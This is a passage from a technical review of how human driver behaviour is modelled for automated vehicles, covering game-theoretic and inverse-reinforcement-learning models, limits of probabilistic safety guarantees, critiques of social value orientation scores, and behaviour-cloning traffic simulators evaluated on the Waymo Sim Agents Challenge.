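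Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, fitted a Nash game to 819 vehicles at four junctions in Washington, D.C. Each driver has ten parameters, including weights on speed, smoothness, following distance and avoiding conflicts. The game reproduced the paths used for fitting with an average error of 1.00 metre when it was given the time and place at which each vehicle finished. On 96 vehicles not used in the fitting, with only the route given, the error was 7.42 metres over about eight seconds. Most of this error was in timing, partly because the recordings don't include the traffic signals.

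Khakpour and colleagues compared the game with an inverse reinforcement learning model, which plans against constant-velocity forecasts of the other cars, and with SUMO, a widely used rule-based traffic simulator. They also counted how often the centres of two vehicles came within two metres of each other, which means a crash if the cars are on crossing paths. None of the 90 recorded pairs came that close.

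| Model | Error, end location known | Close approaches | Error, only route known | Close approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash game | 4.33 m | 1 | 7.42 m | 0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 4.16 m | 4 | 8.03 m | 5 |
| SUMO | 4.10 m | 0 | 11.69 m | 2.2 (average of ten runs) |

When the end location is known, the models have nearly the same average error, and the inverse reinforcement learning model's is slightly lower than the game-theoretic model's. But it predicts four close approaches, while the game-theoretic model predicts one. The counts are small, but they illustrate why a test needs to check for crashes separately from average error.

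In a harder test, Khakpour and colleagues used conflicts tighter than any in the recordings. They took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifted one vehicle in each pair in time, so that both would reach the crossing point within two seconds of each other. They then used the game to control both vehicles in 93 such scenes, with average parameters for each type of driver, and the vehicles collided in 43% of them. The recorded drivers had stayed so far apart that the data contained almost no information about the weight on avoiding conflicts. For 71% of the drivers they checked, changing that weight made no noticeable difference to the fit.

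Choosing the conflict and steering weights from safety and comfort targets reduced the collision rate to 12%, and adding a much stiffer penalty for contact reduced it to zero. These changes did not worsen the predictions on recorded traffic. But the weight that matters most in an emergency then comes from the modeller rather than from observed drivers. We also don't know how often people would have crashed in the constructed scenes, so a rate of zero may not be realistic.

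Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, tested only the choice of manoeuvre, by predicting whether drivers in the HighD dataset would cut into a tight gap in the next lane. Drivers did so in 21.5% of cases, so a model that always predicted "stay" would be right 78.5% of the time. The most accurate version of Song's model was right 76.4% of the time. It predicted 24% of the actual cut-ins, and 51% of its cut-in predictions were correct. Another version, which also used the recent history of the interaction, predicted 49% of the actual cut-ins, but 42% of its cut-in predictions were correct.

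Song accepts lower overall accuracy in order to detect a rare and dangerous event, which is reasonable for a warning system. But the training gives extra weight to cut-ins, so the predicted probabilities are too high, and a planner that relied on them would brake more often than it needs to. Song also reports that an older, physics-based game did much worse, detecting 39% of cut-ins with a precision of 4.4%. Those two figures cannot both be right for this mix of cases, because at that detection rate even a model that raised a false alarm every time a driver stayed would have a precision of nearly 10%. The results are also weak evidence for game theory. In both of the versions described here, the value of cutting in doesn't depend on whether the other driver yields, so the other driver's choice has no effect on the prediction.

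The two-stage test works equally well for models without a reward function. In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) had two language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, drive both cars in a simplified merge, and compared them with people who had done the same task in a simulator. When the first car reached the merge point, the average gap between the cars was 3.84 metres with Gemini and 3.85 metres with human drivers. Those averages exclude crashes, so they don't show that Gemini crashed in 25% of its trials, compared with 2.8% for people. The o3 model never crashed, but left an average gap of 9.28 metres.

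Mohammad and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions depended on the same cues as people's. People, Gemini and o3 were all more likely to go first when they had a projected lead at the merge point. For a given lead, people were less likely to go first if they had started out faster than the other driver, while Gemini was more likely to, and o3 showed no clear effect. This kind of check can reveal a model that usually picks the right car but relies on different cues from people. Such a model may fail when the usual combination of speeds and distances changes.

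### Whether drivers act together or in turn

A Nash game also assumes that drivers act at the same time, while a Stackelberg game assumes that they act in turn. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for these patterns in 11,879 interactions from six datasets covering motorways, junctions, roundabouts and city streets.

The analysis compares each car's speed with the speed it would have had if it had followed its route, slowing only for bends and stop lines. A change of behaviour begins when the difference exceeds 0.3 m/s for at least 0.4 seconds. The interaction counts as concurrent if both cars' changes begin within 0.4 seconds of each other, and as sequential if one car clearly changes first. Sometimes only one car changes its behaviour.

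| Interaction | Concurrent | Sequential | Only one car changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | 45–52% | 41–55% | 0–7% |
| Merging | 44–59% | 34–48% | 1–9% |
| Crossing or opposing paths | 34–55% | 34–53% | 3–13% |

Each range runs from the lowest to the highest value across the datasets. Neither pattern dominates, and the balance for the same type of interaction differs between datasets. A modeller therefore can't choose between Nash and Stackelberg just by knowing that the scene is a merge. In sequential interactions, the order of the cars was stable in 80 to 100% of cases. This supports the idea of a lasting leader and follower, although Li and colleagues still count the order as stable if it reverses once.

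However, the car that moves first may not be leading. On the ramp, M's driver might slow down before R has done anything, expecting R to merge. M would then change speed first, yet be the one giving way. Two cars that brake together may both be reacting to a third. Li and colleagues caution that their measurements concern only visible behaviour and can't establish what drivers know, what they want or how they decide.

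They also searched for responses. Averaged over the datasets, a car began a new change of speed after the other car's change in 41% of the cases they could assess. In the other 59%, the car had already started to change speed. The calculation excludes cases with no response at all. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is surprisingly fast given that Khakpour and colleagues' fitted delays between an event and a driver's perception of it have a median of 1.31 seconds. Those delays are uncertain, but many of the apparent responses may be anticipation or reactions to something else in the scene.

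A game can also be tested by how well it predicts what drivers do. Khakpour and colleagues compared their Nash game with two variants that use the same costs. In one, each driver plans against a fixed forecast of the others, and in the other, all the drivers minimise their total cost as a team. All three fitted the training data almost equally well, with errors between 1.00 and 1.05 metres. They differed only on new vehicles. Among drivers who had someone to interact with, the Nash game was 0.47 metres more accurate than independent planning and 0.42 metres more accurate than the team version. Among those with nobody nearby, the advantage shrank to 0.07 and 0.15 metres. This is good evidence that drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own goals, but the gain is only about 6% of the error, and the comparison did not include a Stackelberg version.

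### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of irrationality

The noisy-rational formula allows for random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much systematic mistakes distort an inferred reward. Nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they simulated people whose rewards they had chosen.

Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state for a perfectly rational agent:

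V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a)·[r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The agent picks the action a with the highest total of immediate reward r and later value. P is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the discount factor γ sets how much later value counts. Chan and colleagues modelled different kinds of irrational people by changing one part of the equation at a time.

| Part of the equation | Resulting behaviour |
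|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Random slips, as in the noisy-rational model |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| Size of rewards | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards over time | Attention to the most intense moment only |
| Weight or number of future steps | Short-sightedness |

They then inferred each simulated person's reward from their actions, once with the correct model of the person and once wrongly assuming that the person was noisy-rational. The wrong assumption sometimes gave worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping the prior, the probabilities assigned to each possible reward before any observation.

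More evidence can make an estimate worse. Suppose R's planner gives equal probability to M's driver being careful or careless. In its noisy-rational model, a careful driver eases off 90% of the time in a certain situation and a careless one 30% of the time. M's driver holds speed on three occasions. The probability of that is 0.1³ = 0.001 for a careful driver and 0.7³ = 0.343 for a careless one, so the probability that the driver is careful drops from 50% to 0.3%. If the driver is careful but looks only a second ahead, and the danger is three seconds away, the planner now gives a 99.7% probability to the false conclusion that the driver is careless, and further observations like these will raise it.

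The damage is often avoidable. In many of the simulations by Chan and colleagues, assuming the right type of irrationality gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality, even when its assumed strength was wrong. Knowing that a person was short-sighted also helped, even without knowing in which way. When the model treated someone who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps as someone who discounted the future steeply, or the reverse, the inference was still better than under noisy rationality.

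With a correct model of the driver, irrational behaviour can reveal more about the driver's objective than rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues tried to infer which of four weights a driver placed on speed in a simulated merge. They scored the inference by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true weight. A blind guess among four scores 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps (0.7 seconds) ahead, the loss was 1.383, barely better than guessing, because the driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight. When the driver planned three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, because that driver would swerve off the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough. Siebinga and colleagues' models had an even shorter planning horizon, and 15% of them left the road, perhaps for a similar reason.

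All of this evidence comes from simulated people with one known bias each, mostly in artificial environments with only ten states. Real drivers combine several biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that behaviour alone cannot show which ones. A modeller therefore needs outside knowledge of how far ahead drivers look and what they fail to notice, and needs to check whether the inferred weights change when those assumptions do. If a driver appears careless under an assumed five-second horizon but careful under a two-second one, the recording alone does not show whether the driver is careless.

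### Whether the probabilities can support a safety guarantee

Some planners use the predicted probabilities to guarantee safety. They compute a region that should contain the other car's path with probability 1 − δ, and keep out of it. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, examined how small δ can be before the guarantee becomes meaningless. If a guarantee covers ten seconds of driving and δ is 0.001, a car can expect a violation about every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate that human drivers achieve a δ below 10⁻⁷ and argue that automated cars need 10⁻⁸, or one violation in roughly 30 years of continuous driving. The planners they reviewed used values of 0.001 or more.

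The models were tested on HighD under very favourable conditions. Every test scene had close matches in the training data, the model knew which lane the driver was heading for, and the prediction had to hold for only two seconds at a time. The most common assumption, that deviations from the expected path follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), was roughly accurate down to a δ of 0.01. Below that, the predicted frequency of rare movements was often wrong by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better. At a δ of about 10⁻⁷, the predicted region also extended into the neighbouring lanes, so a planner that stayed out of it could hardly ever drive alongside another vehicle.

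Cheng and colleagues extend this conclusion to the noisy-rational model. If a driver's reward falls with the squared distance from a best path x̂, the formula gives

P(x) ∝ exp(−β(x − x̂)²)

which is itself a bell curve, with a width set by β. The argument is correct for that reward. A reward with separate terms for lanes and collisions, or a choice among a few dozen candidate paths, gives a different distribution, which Cheng and colleagues did not test. It would still be surprising if such a model got one-in-a-hundred-million events right, because its weights come from ordinary driving and the exponential form is an assumption about the tails, where there are hardly any data.

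Cheng and colleagues also drew the region without assuming a bell curve, as the smallest one that contains the required share of recorded paths. This worked better than assuming one for δ above 0.1, but it also failed for rarer events. The data needed grew in proportion to 1/δ, as learning theory predicts, because a one-in-a-million event appears about once in a million observations. If this trend continues to a δ of 10⁻⁸, the method would need trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. All the cars and lorries in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018.

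The target of 10⁻⁸ may be stricter than prediction requires, because a car that leaves its predicted region usually hits nothing, and a planner can still brake. But the bell curve fails at a δ of 0.01, so the rest of the system would have to make up six orders of magnitude. Engineers often close such gaps with redundancy, such as several sensors that are unlikely to fail at the same moment. Cheng and colleagues point out that this depends on independent failures, which is not a fair assumption for predictions of human behaviour. If M's driver does something that people almost never do, several models trained on similar traffic will probably all fail to predict it.

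One proposal combines learned predictions of what drivers usually do with explicit rules about what they will not do. For example, a rule might be that a driver who has yielded to a merging car won't then speed up and hit it. R's planner could rely on this rule instead of estimating the tiny probability of such a collision from data. But some drivers will break any rule, through distraction or malice, so a guarantee based on the rule holds only as long as M's driver follows it.

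## When an inferred objective is read as aggressiveness or altruism

The numbers in an objective-based model have names such as "collision weight" and "social value orientation", which can make them sound like facts about a person's character. MIT News described Schwarting and colleagues' system as an algorithm that used a small snippet of motion to label the surrounding cars' behaviour as cooperative, altruistic or egoistic. But VentureBeat's *MIT's AI scores driver egotism to make autonomous vehicles more assertive* (2019) noted that merging drivers scored as more competitive than others. The same person may merge on one trip and already be on the main road on another, so the score may reflect the task more than the person.

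Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving*, call SVO a "stable personality trait", but they recalculate it at every moment as

φ = arctan(distance the neighbouring car has just moved / distance the driver has just moved)

Both cars move for the same length of time, so the score is the ratio of their speeds expressed as an angle. If R and M are both travelling at 30 m/s, M's driver scores 45°, which is prosocial. If R slows to 15 m/s, the score drops to 27°, which is more selfish by this measure, even though M's speed hasn't changed.

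### How missing reasons end up in the weights

Most cases are less obvious because the error happens during fitting. When no feature represents a driver's reason for acting, as with the driver who moved right to catch an exit, that reason can affect only the weights on other features. Someone then reads those weights as a description of what the driver cares about.

Siebinga and colleagues studied lane changes with a model in which the penalty for entering the zone around another car depends only on the positions of the two cars, not on how fast the gap is changing. Suppose a driver moves into the left lane 25 metres behind a car that is pulling away. The manoeuvre is safe because the gap is growing, but the penalty is the same as if the driver were closing in fast. Since the driver has moved from a low penalty to a higher one, the procedure can fit the manoeuvre only by giving collisions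 a low weight.

When the fitted model drove in the same scene, moving left still carried a penalty, so the simulated driver stayed in the right-hand lane and came up behind the slower vehicle ahead. The collision weight was too low to make it brake, and it crashed. The real driver had changed lane and avoided that vehicle. Fitting the weights to real driving made the predictions worse, since the same flawed reward with hand-chosen weights would probably have got only the timing of the lane change wrong.

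Anyone who looked only at the weights would conclude that these drivers hardly minded crashing, and a planner could overestimate people's aggressiveness in this way. Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing the zone with a feature based on time to collision, so that pulling in behind a faster car would no longer count as dangerous. That would correct this error, but the researchers could identify it only by watching individual clips and working out what the reward was missing.

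### A careless driver or a mistaken one

A sensible feature can still mislead if the driver perceives the situation differently from the modeller. Suppose M's driver can either go first or let R in, and the noisy-rational formula gives

log-odds of going first = 2 − w × perceived risk

The 2 is the advantage of going first when there is no risk, and w is how much the driver minds risk. The modeller calculates from the cars' positions and speeds that the risk is 1. Two very different drivers would behave identically:

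| M's driver | w | Perceived risk | Goes first | Goes first at a clearly seen risk of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.61 | 1 | 80% | 69% |
| Careful, but misjudges the gap | 1.5 | 0.41 | 80% | 27% |

The formula contains only the product of w and the perceived risk, which is about 0.61 for both drivers, so more recordings of the same kind of merge would not tell them apart. The modeller, who takes the risk to be 1, would give both a weight of 0.61 and call both careless. Leaving a reason out of the model can have the same effect. A careful driver who sees the risk correctly, but for whom reaching an exit is worth an extra 0.89 points, also goes first 80% of the time.

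The mistake affects R's next decision. If the risk rises to 2 and M's driver can see it clearly, a planner that wrongly classifies the driver as careless will predict that M goes first in 69% of cases, and will probably hold R back. The careful driver would have let R in nearly three times out of four. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a planner that classifies a careless driver as careful will predict that M yields, and may move R into M's path.

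R can gather some evidence by making itself easier to see. If R signals and the careful driver then perceives the full risk of 1, the probability that the careful driver goes first falls from 80% to 62%. The careless driver had already seen the risk and still goes first 80% of the time. If R's planner initially considers the two equally likely and M then yields, the probability that M's driver is the careful one rises to only about 65%, so a single response is weak evidence of which driver it is.

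Sometimes the wrong description doesn't make the prediction worse. A driver who always perceives 41% of the true risk, perhaps because they judge speed badly, will behave almost exactly like the careless driver in every situation. R's planner can safely use the fitted weight. But a crash investigator cannot treat the two drivers alike, because one ignored a danger and the other failed to recognise it.

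### Left turns at a junction in Shanghai

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, examined how an inferred preference varies with what drivers are doing. They filmed a junction in Shanghai during the afternoon rush hour, where drivers turning left have to cross the path of oncoming traffic. This gave them 613 encounters between a left-turning car and an oncoming one. Their measure resembles SVO, but it replaces the other driver's reward with a group reward:

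utility = cos(θ)·individual reward + sin(θ)·group reward

The individual reward covers making progress and keeping to the expected path. The group reward is higher when the two cars stay further apart at their closest point, and when that point comes later. Zhao and colleagues made this change because avoiding a crash benefits both drivers, so it is hard to assign to either one. A driver with a positive θ is classed as cooperative, one with a θ near zero as selfish, and one with a negative θ as competitive. To estimate a driver's θ, they simulate the driver with many values of θ and average those values, giving the most weight to the ones whose simulated paths are most like the real path.

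| What happened | Average θ, left-turning driver | Average θ, oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|
| Left-turning driver yielded | 11° | 1° |
| Left-turning driver went first, cooperatively | 15° | 3° |
| Left-turning driver went first, competitively | −19° | −2° |

The oncoming drivers, who had right of way, scored close to zero throughout. This is more plausibly because they used their priority as other drivers expected than because they were selfish. Many of them would probably have yielded, and scored higher, if they had been turning left. This cannot be confirmed for any individual, because the recordings do not show the same person in both situations.

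The score also depends on the shape of the turn. Cooperative left-turning drivers took a straighter line, which moved the point of conflict further from the oncoming car. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a way of cooperating, but a driver might take the same line out of habit or because of where the car was waiting.

Competitive scores are even harder to read as aggressiveness. In one encounter, the oncoming car was on course to go first, but its driver kept slowing down to let the other car turn left. The turning driver accelerated into the gap, which produced a competitive score, then slowed down and scored as cooperative once the cars were safely apart. Accelerating was cooperative in the ordinary sense, because the driver was accepting an offer to go first. If the driver had waited, both might have stopped, each expecting the other to go.

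Drivers who turned competitively also tended to start with more room. At constant speeds, they would have cleared the conflict point 3.51 seconds ahead of the oncoming car, compared with 2.77 seconds for those who went first cooperatively, though the evidence for this difference is suggestive (p = 0.07). The final gaps did not differ significantly, so the data do not show that competitive turns were more dangerous, though this does not prove the turns were equally safe.

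Zhao and colleagues then simulated both styles. With a lead of 2.5 seconds, the competitive driver crashed and the cooperative one did not. With 3.5 seconds, neither crashed, and the competitive driver made about the same progress but left a smaller gap. Driving competitively gained almost nothing in the modelled rewards, yet real drivers repeatedly did it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it makes clear to the other driver who is going first. The simulation cannot show whether this or some other benefit missing from the reward explains the behaviour, but either way a low score need not mean that a driver wants to make things worse for others.

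### Habit, limited view and reaction time

Habit can even make a movement look like the opposite of what the driver intends. In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, drivers who yielded to a pedestrian steered more towards them, while drivers who did not yield steered slightly away. The paper suggests that drivers may be unconsciously applying habits from walking. A reward based only on distance would score the yielding drivers as less considerate while they were giving way.

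A limited view has a similar effect. A drone above the ramp films R from the start, but a barrier or a lorry may hide R from M's driver. If the model assumes that M's driver could see everything in the recording, it will attribute the driver's failure to respond to a lack of concern for R.

Reaction time matters because these models use so little evidence. Khakpour and colleagues fitted a median perception delay of 1.31 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels about 20 metres. A model that leaves out the delay can fit those 20 metres by assigning the driver a low weight on others' safety. Zhou and colleagues infer a driver's SVO angle from three seconds of movement, so a delay of this length could take up more than 40% of their evidence.

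### Social value orientation as a trait

Psychologists measure SVO by asking people to divide money. In the widely used Slider Measure, a person makes six choices about how much they and a stranger should receive, and the average amounts give the angle:

φ = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

Someone who keeps 85 points on average and gives the other person 70 scores about 30°, which the usual cut-offs class as prosocial. The screen shows both payoffs in the same currency, so the person knows exactly how many points each choice gives to each of them. In traffic, the modeller has to guess both drivers' rewards before calculating an angle. The two angles therefore don't necessarily measure the same thing, even though they share a name and a similar formula.

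Some evidence suggests that the questionnaire angle measures a trait. *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) followed users of an online work platform over four years, starting with 1,009 people. The correlation between people's earlier and later rankings was 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four, where 1 would mean that nobody's position changed. People's scores were more stable than their behaviour in simple economic games, but less stable than their results on a short personality test.

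The most stable part was whether people took the other person's benefit into account at all. The choice between a prosocial and an altruistic division had a correlation of only 0.24 over four years. Driving models that distinguish prosocial from altruistic drivers therefore rely on one of the least stable parts of the measure. The choice of questionnaire matters too. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* finds only moderate agreement between the Slider Measure and the Triple Dominance Measure, which sorts people into prosocial, individualistic and competitive types.

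Social value orientation (SVO) predicts cooperation in experiments. According to *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, 81 of the 82 papers in one meta-analysis reported that prosocial people cooperated more than selfish people. But when there was a financial incentive to cooperate, selfish people cooperated about as much as prosocial people. Avoiding a crash is a strong incentive to give way, so SVO may make less difference on the road than in the laboratory.

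A lot of earlier work had assumed that SVO affects who goes first, but Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) knew of no study that had checked this. In *Who goes first?*, they tested it with 32 pairs of people. One person in each pair drove a simulator while the other walked in a virtual-reality room, and they met at crossings with and without zebra markings. The pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus stop when the car was between three and seven seconds away. The pairs made 1,279 crossings in total, and everyone then completed the Slider Measure.

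SVO had no significant effect on whether the pedestrian went first (p = 0.74). Each extra second before the car arrived multiplied the odds that the pedestrian went first by about 6.4, and removing the zebra crossing divided them by about 160. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of SVO. For a 20° difference in SVO between the two people, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly halving the odds to nearly tripling them. Even the top of that range is smaller than the effect of an extra 0.6 seconds before the car arrives.

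SVO did have a small effect on hesitation. Pedestrians who were more altruistic than the driver took longer to step out, by about a third of a second for a 20° difference. The questionnaire scores are a little suspect because they averaged about 53°, compared with 24° in Frei and colleagues' sample, and because people completed the questionnaire after the crossings, which may have influenced their answers.

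The meaning of a high score also seems to depend on the place. Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026), in *Social values behind the wheel*, asked 947 drivers in the West Midlands, Athens and Valencia how likely they were to speed in various situations. Drivers who admitted to speeding in general also expected to speed in these situations. This link was weaker among more prosocial drivers in the West Midlands but stronger among them in Athens, and Valencia showed no clear pattern. Perhaps considerate drivers in some places match the speed of the traffic rather than keep to the speed limit, but the survey did not measure local norms or how people actually drove.

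A direct test of whether inferred SVO measures the psychological trait would compare the angle inferred from each person's driving with that person's questionnaire score. The simulator experiment recorded both movements and questionnaire answers, but compared the answers only with outcomes such as who went first. No one seems to have done the direct test yet.

### Three objections to equating concern with responsibility

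Some planners treat concern for others' welfare as a form of responsibility. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) raise three objections to this in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, and instead define responsibility as how far each road user departs from their desired behaviour to keep the interaction safe.

Their first objection is that other people's objectives are uncertain. To calculate how much M's driver cares about R's reward, the modeller has to know what R wants, which is still difficult to infer from behaviour, especially with several road users. *SocialDriveGen* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that M's driver usually does not know R's goal either. The driver cannot tell whether R is late for work or about to take the next exit, and so cannot weigh R's full reward in the way the SVO formula assumes. *SocialDriveGen* limits a driver's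 concern to what the driver can plausibly infer, such as the other person's safety and comfort.

Remy and colleagues also object that a single objective mixes many considerations, including safety, effort and the person's destination. In the earlier ramp example, easing off was worth 1 to M's driver and holding speed was worth 2, so a driver who eased off needed an SVO angle of at least 27°. Suppose this driver dislikes being close to other cars more than the modeller assumed, so holding speed is really worth only 0.5. An entirely selfish driver would then ease off, and the modeller would mistake self-protection for concern about R.

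An SVO angle can also fail to distinguish reckless drivers from selfish ones, as Tian and colleagues point out. A selfish driver cares a lot about their own safety and little about other people's, while a reckless driver cares little about either. The angle measures only the balance between the two concerns, so both drivers could have an angle of 0°. Tian and colleagues add a second number for the overall strength of concern, which they use to create varied drivers for a simulator. The developer of a simulator can choose both numbers, but a modeller would have to estimate both for a real driver from the same few seconds of movement.

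Finally, Remy and colleagues object to the assumption that people choose nearly optimal actions. If M's driver yields out of habit or copies the car in front, the driver may not be weighing rewards, which is what the angle is meant to measure. The assumption also excludes models that learn behaviour directly, such as behaviour cloning. The competitive left turns in Shanghai support this objection, since Zhao and colleagues think a planner optimising their rewards would be unlikely to produce such turns.

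Better data could reduce the uncertainty about objectives, and a richer model of the driver could relax the assumption that people drive near-optimally. The mixture of motives is a more fundamental problem for judging responsibility, because even a perfectly accurate weight on another person's reward would not show whether someone drove safely. If M's driver brakes hard to let R in while a lorry is close behind, the driver may score as altruistic while risking a rear-end collision.

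### Prediction without a personality

Despite these objections, a preference score can improve predictions if it captures what a driver is doing now and that behaviour continues for another second or two. Schwarting and colleagues found such an improvement. In Zhao and colleagues' data, estimating θ reduced the average position error by 9.0% and the error at the final predicted position by 14.5%, compared with the same model without the estimate. These predictions covered only 1.2 seconds, and predicting how someone will drive next week is much harder.

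The score depends on the reward the modeller chooses, but perhaps not entirely. Zhao and colleagues repeated the estimate for one encounter with a different measure of efficiency, and again with an added term for comfort. The precision changed, but θ rose and fell in much the same way. This gives some reassurance about those two choices, though only from a single encounter. They did not vary the group reward, so its effect on the score remains untested.

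They also tested whether the score could help an automated car turn left through a continuous stream of simulated traffic. A planner that assumed everyone was selfish came to a standstill when it had no lead over the oncoming cars. Planners that estimated θ could use smaller gaps when an oncoming driver was cooperative, but one of them ignored how the other driver would respond to its movements, and it crashed in some runs. The simulated drivers had preference values built in, which favours a planner designed to estimate them.

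Used this way, the score temporarily summarises one encounter. In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, it fades back towards zero after one of the cars has crossed. A planner can let it fade and start again with the next interaction. An insurer who kept the score as a record of the driver's aggressiveness would be assuming that it stays the same across tasks and places, and there is little evidence for that so far.

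## How to build and test a behaviour-cloning model of traffic

A behaviour-cloning model predicts what M's driver will do without inferring whether the driver is selfish or considerate. Of the hundred drivers in M's position, 73 eased off and 27 held speed. Inverse reinforcement learning turned those counts into a difference between two reward weights, whereas a clone only has to learn that easing off has a probability of 0.73 in a scene like this one. Learning which scenes are alike is the hard part, since no recording will match R and M's situation exactly.

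### From recordings to a policy

The modeller first cuts the recordings into examples, each pairing a situation with what the road user did next. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, does this for a single car in CARLA, a driving simulator whose autopilot is the driver to be imitated. Each example pairs a quarter of a second of camera images, laser scans, speed, acceleration and points marking the lane ahead with the throttle, brake and steering that the autopilot applied. Kieto drops frames in which the camera and laser readings are too far apart in time, and examples in which it is unclear whether the car is turning. The second filter makes the results easier to analyse but removes some of the moments when a turn begins.

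Models of whole traffic scenes usually work from a map and the positions of road users instead of camera images. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) describes how SMART, the network used in the INTERACT planner and the merge experiment, does this. SMART breaks the lines on the map into pieces about five metres long, matches each piece to one of 1,024 standard shapes, and combines these with the recent movements of every road user nearby.

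The modeller then chooses the network's output. The simplest is one acceleration and one steering value. A mixture model instead gives several typical actions or trajectories, each with a probability and a spread. SMART uses a fixed list of 2,048 short movements, called motion tokens, made by grouping similar stretches of recorded driving. Each token covers half a second, so an eight-second future is a sequence of 16 tokens. The network gives every token a probability of coming next, much as a language model does for words.

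Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to minimise

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where N is the number of examples and π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the person took. If M's driver eased off and the clone had given that a probability of 0.7, the example adds 0.36 to the sum. If the clone had given it 0.1, the example adds 2.30. Over many similar examples, the loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies, which for the hundred drivers means 0.73 and 0.27. For continuous actions, Rahmani and colleagues note, modellers typically minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded action instead.

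To simulate traffic, the modeller runs the clone in closed loop. The clone draws a token for each road user, moves them all accordingly, and takes the new scene as its next input. SMART draws each road user's token for a given half-second independently. If road users R and M each have a 50% chance of going for the gap, both will go in a quarter of the simulated futures, and neither can respond until the next token half a second later, by which time a car at 30 m/s has travelled 15 metres.

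### Why a clone needs several possible futures

Suppose R and M will reach the merge point together if both keep their speed. Half of the recorded drivers in M's position accelerated at 1 m/s² and the other half braked at 1 m/s². After four seconds, the first group was eight metres ahead of where they would have been at constant speed, and the second group was eight metres behind. A clone that produces one action and is trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which is zero acceleration. None of the drivers did that, and unlike accelerating or braking, it leads to a collision if R also keeps its speed.

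The average also scores better. Its squared error is 64 in every case, whereas a model that always predicts acceleration has an error of zero half the time and 256 the other half, for a mean of 128. More data would not help, because the average is the prediction that minimises expected squared error.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues ran into this problem while training a planner for a single car. In one version, they let the car follow its most likely action and then trained it to return to the recorded path, even if the recorded driver had gone a different way. This pulled all the planner's options towards the same path. The average position error was 1.18 metres, lower than the 1.31 metres for the version they recommend, but the car left the road in 1.4% of cases instead of 0.35%.

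Mixtures and tokens solve this by giving "go" and "yield" separate probabilities, so M goes in some sampled futures and yields in others. A mixture can still blur choices if it has too few components or learns to use only some of them. Tokens separate the choices more reliably, but they limit every road user to movements on the list.

### What the clone takes for granted

Building a clone doesn't require assuming that M's driver chooses well, plans five seconds ahead or weighs progress against risk. If drivers often misjudge a certain kind of gap, the clone can reproduce the misjudgement even if nobody has explained it. Cloning also involves assumptions, but they are easier to overlook because they don't appear in a formula.

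The recordings must resemble the traffic in which the clone will operate. A clone trained on German motorway drivers, for instance, learns their habit of keeping right.

The input must include whatever the drivers responded to. In Kieto's data, the points marking the lane ahead always follow the first branch that the simulator lists at a junction, even when the autopilot takes another. Almost identical inputs before a turn can therefore be paired with different actions, and the policy cannot predict which one the autopilot will take. If M's driver yields because R's driver waved, and the dataset contains only positions, the clone will model the yielding as random.

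Finally, the network must be able to represent the behaviour. A network that predicts a single action cannot represent a driver who might go or yield, however good the data and inputs are.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known public test of these models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). Its scenes are 9.1-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, at ten frames per second. According to *TerraZero* (2026), a model receives the first 1.1 seconds and simulates the remaining eight for up to 128 road users. It does this 32 times for each scene, so the organisers can compare a range of simulated futures with the one that happened.

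The rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents* require the model to move the automated car as well as the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. At each step, the model must choose the automated car's movement independently of everyone else's, given what has happened so far. In principle, a developer could then replace the simulated automated car with a new version of the real software.

The score uses ten measures. Four concern motion (speed and acceleration, both along the path and in turning), three concern interactions (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and three concern the map (leaving the road, distance to its edge and running red lights). For each measure, the organisers estimate the probability of the recorded value from the 32 simulations. If the real car was travelling at 12 m/s at a certain moment, and eight of the 32 simulated cars were in the same narrow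 speed band, the model gets a likelihood of roughly 0.25 for that speed. The final realism score is a weighted mean. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that collisions have extra weight.

Even a perfect simulator would score below 1. If half of all drivers in a given scene go and half yield, the correct probability for either outcome is 0.5. The gap between a model's score and 1 therefore doesn't measure how unrealistic the model is.

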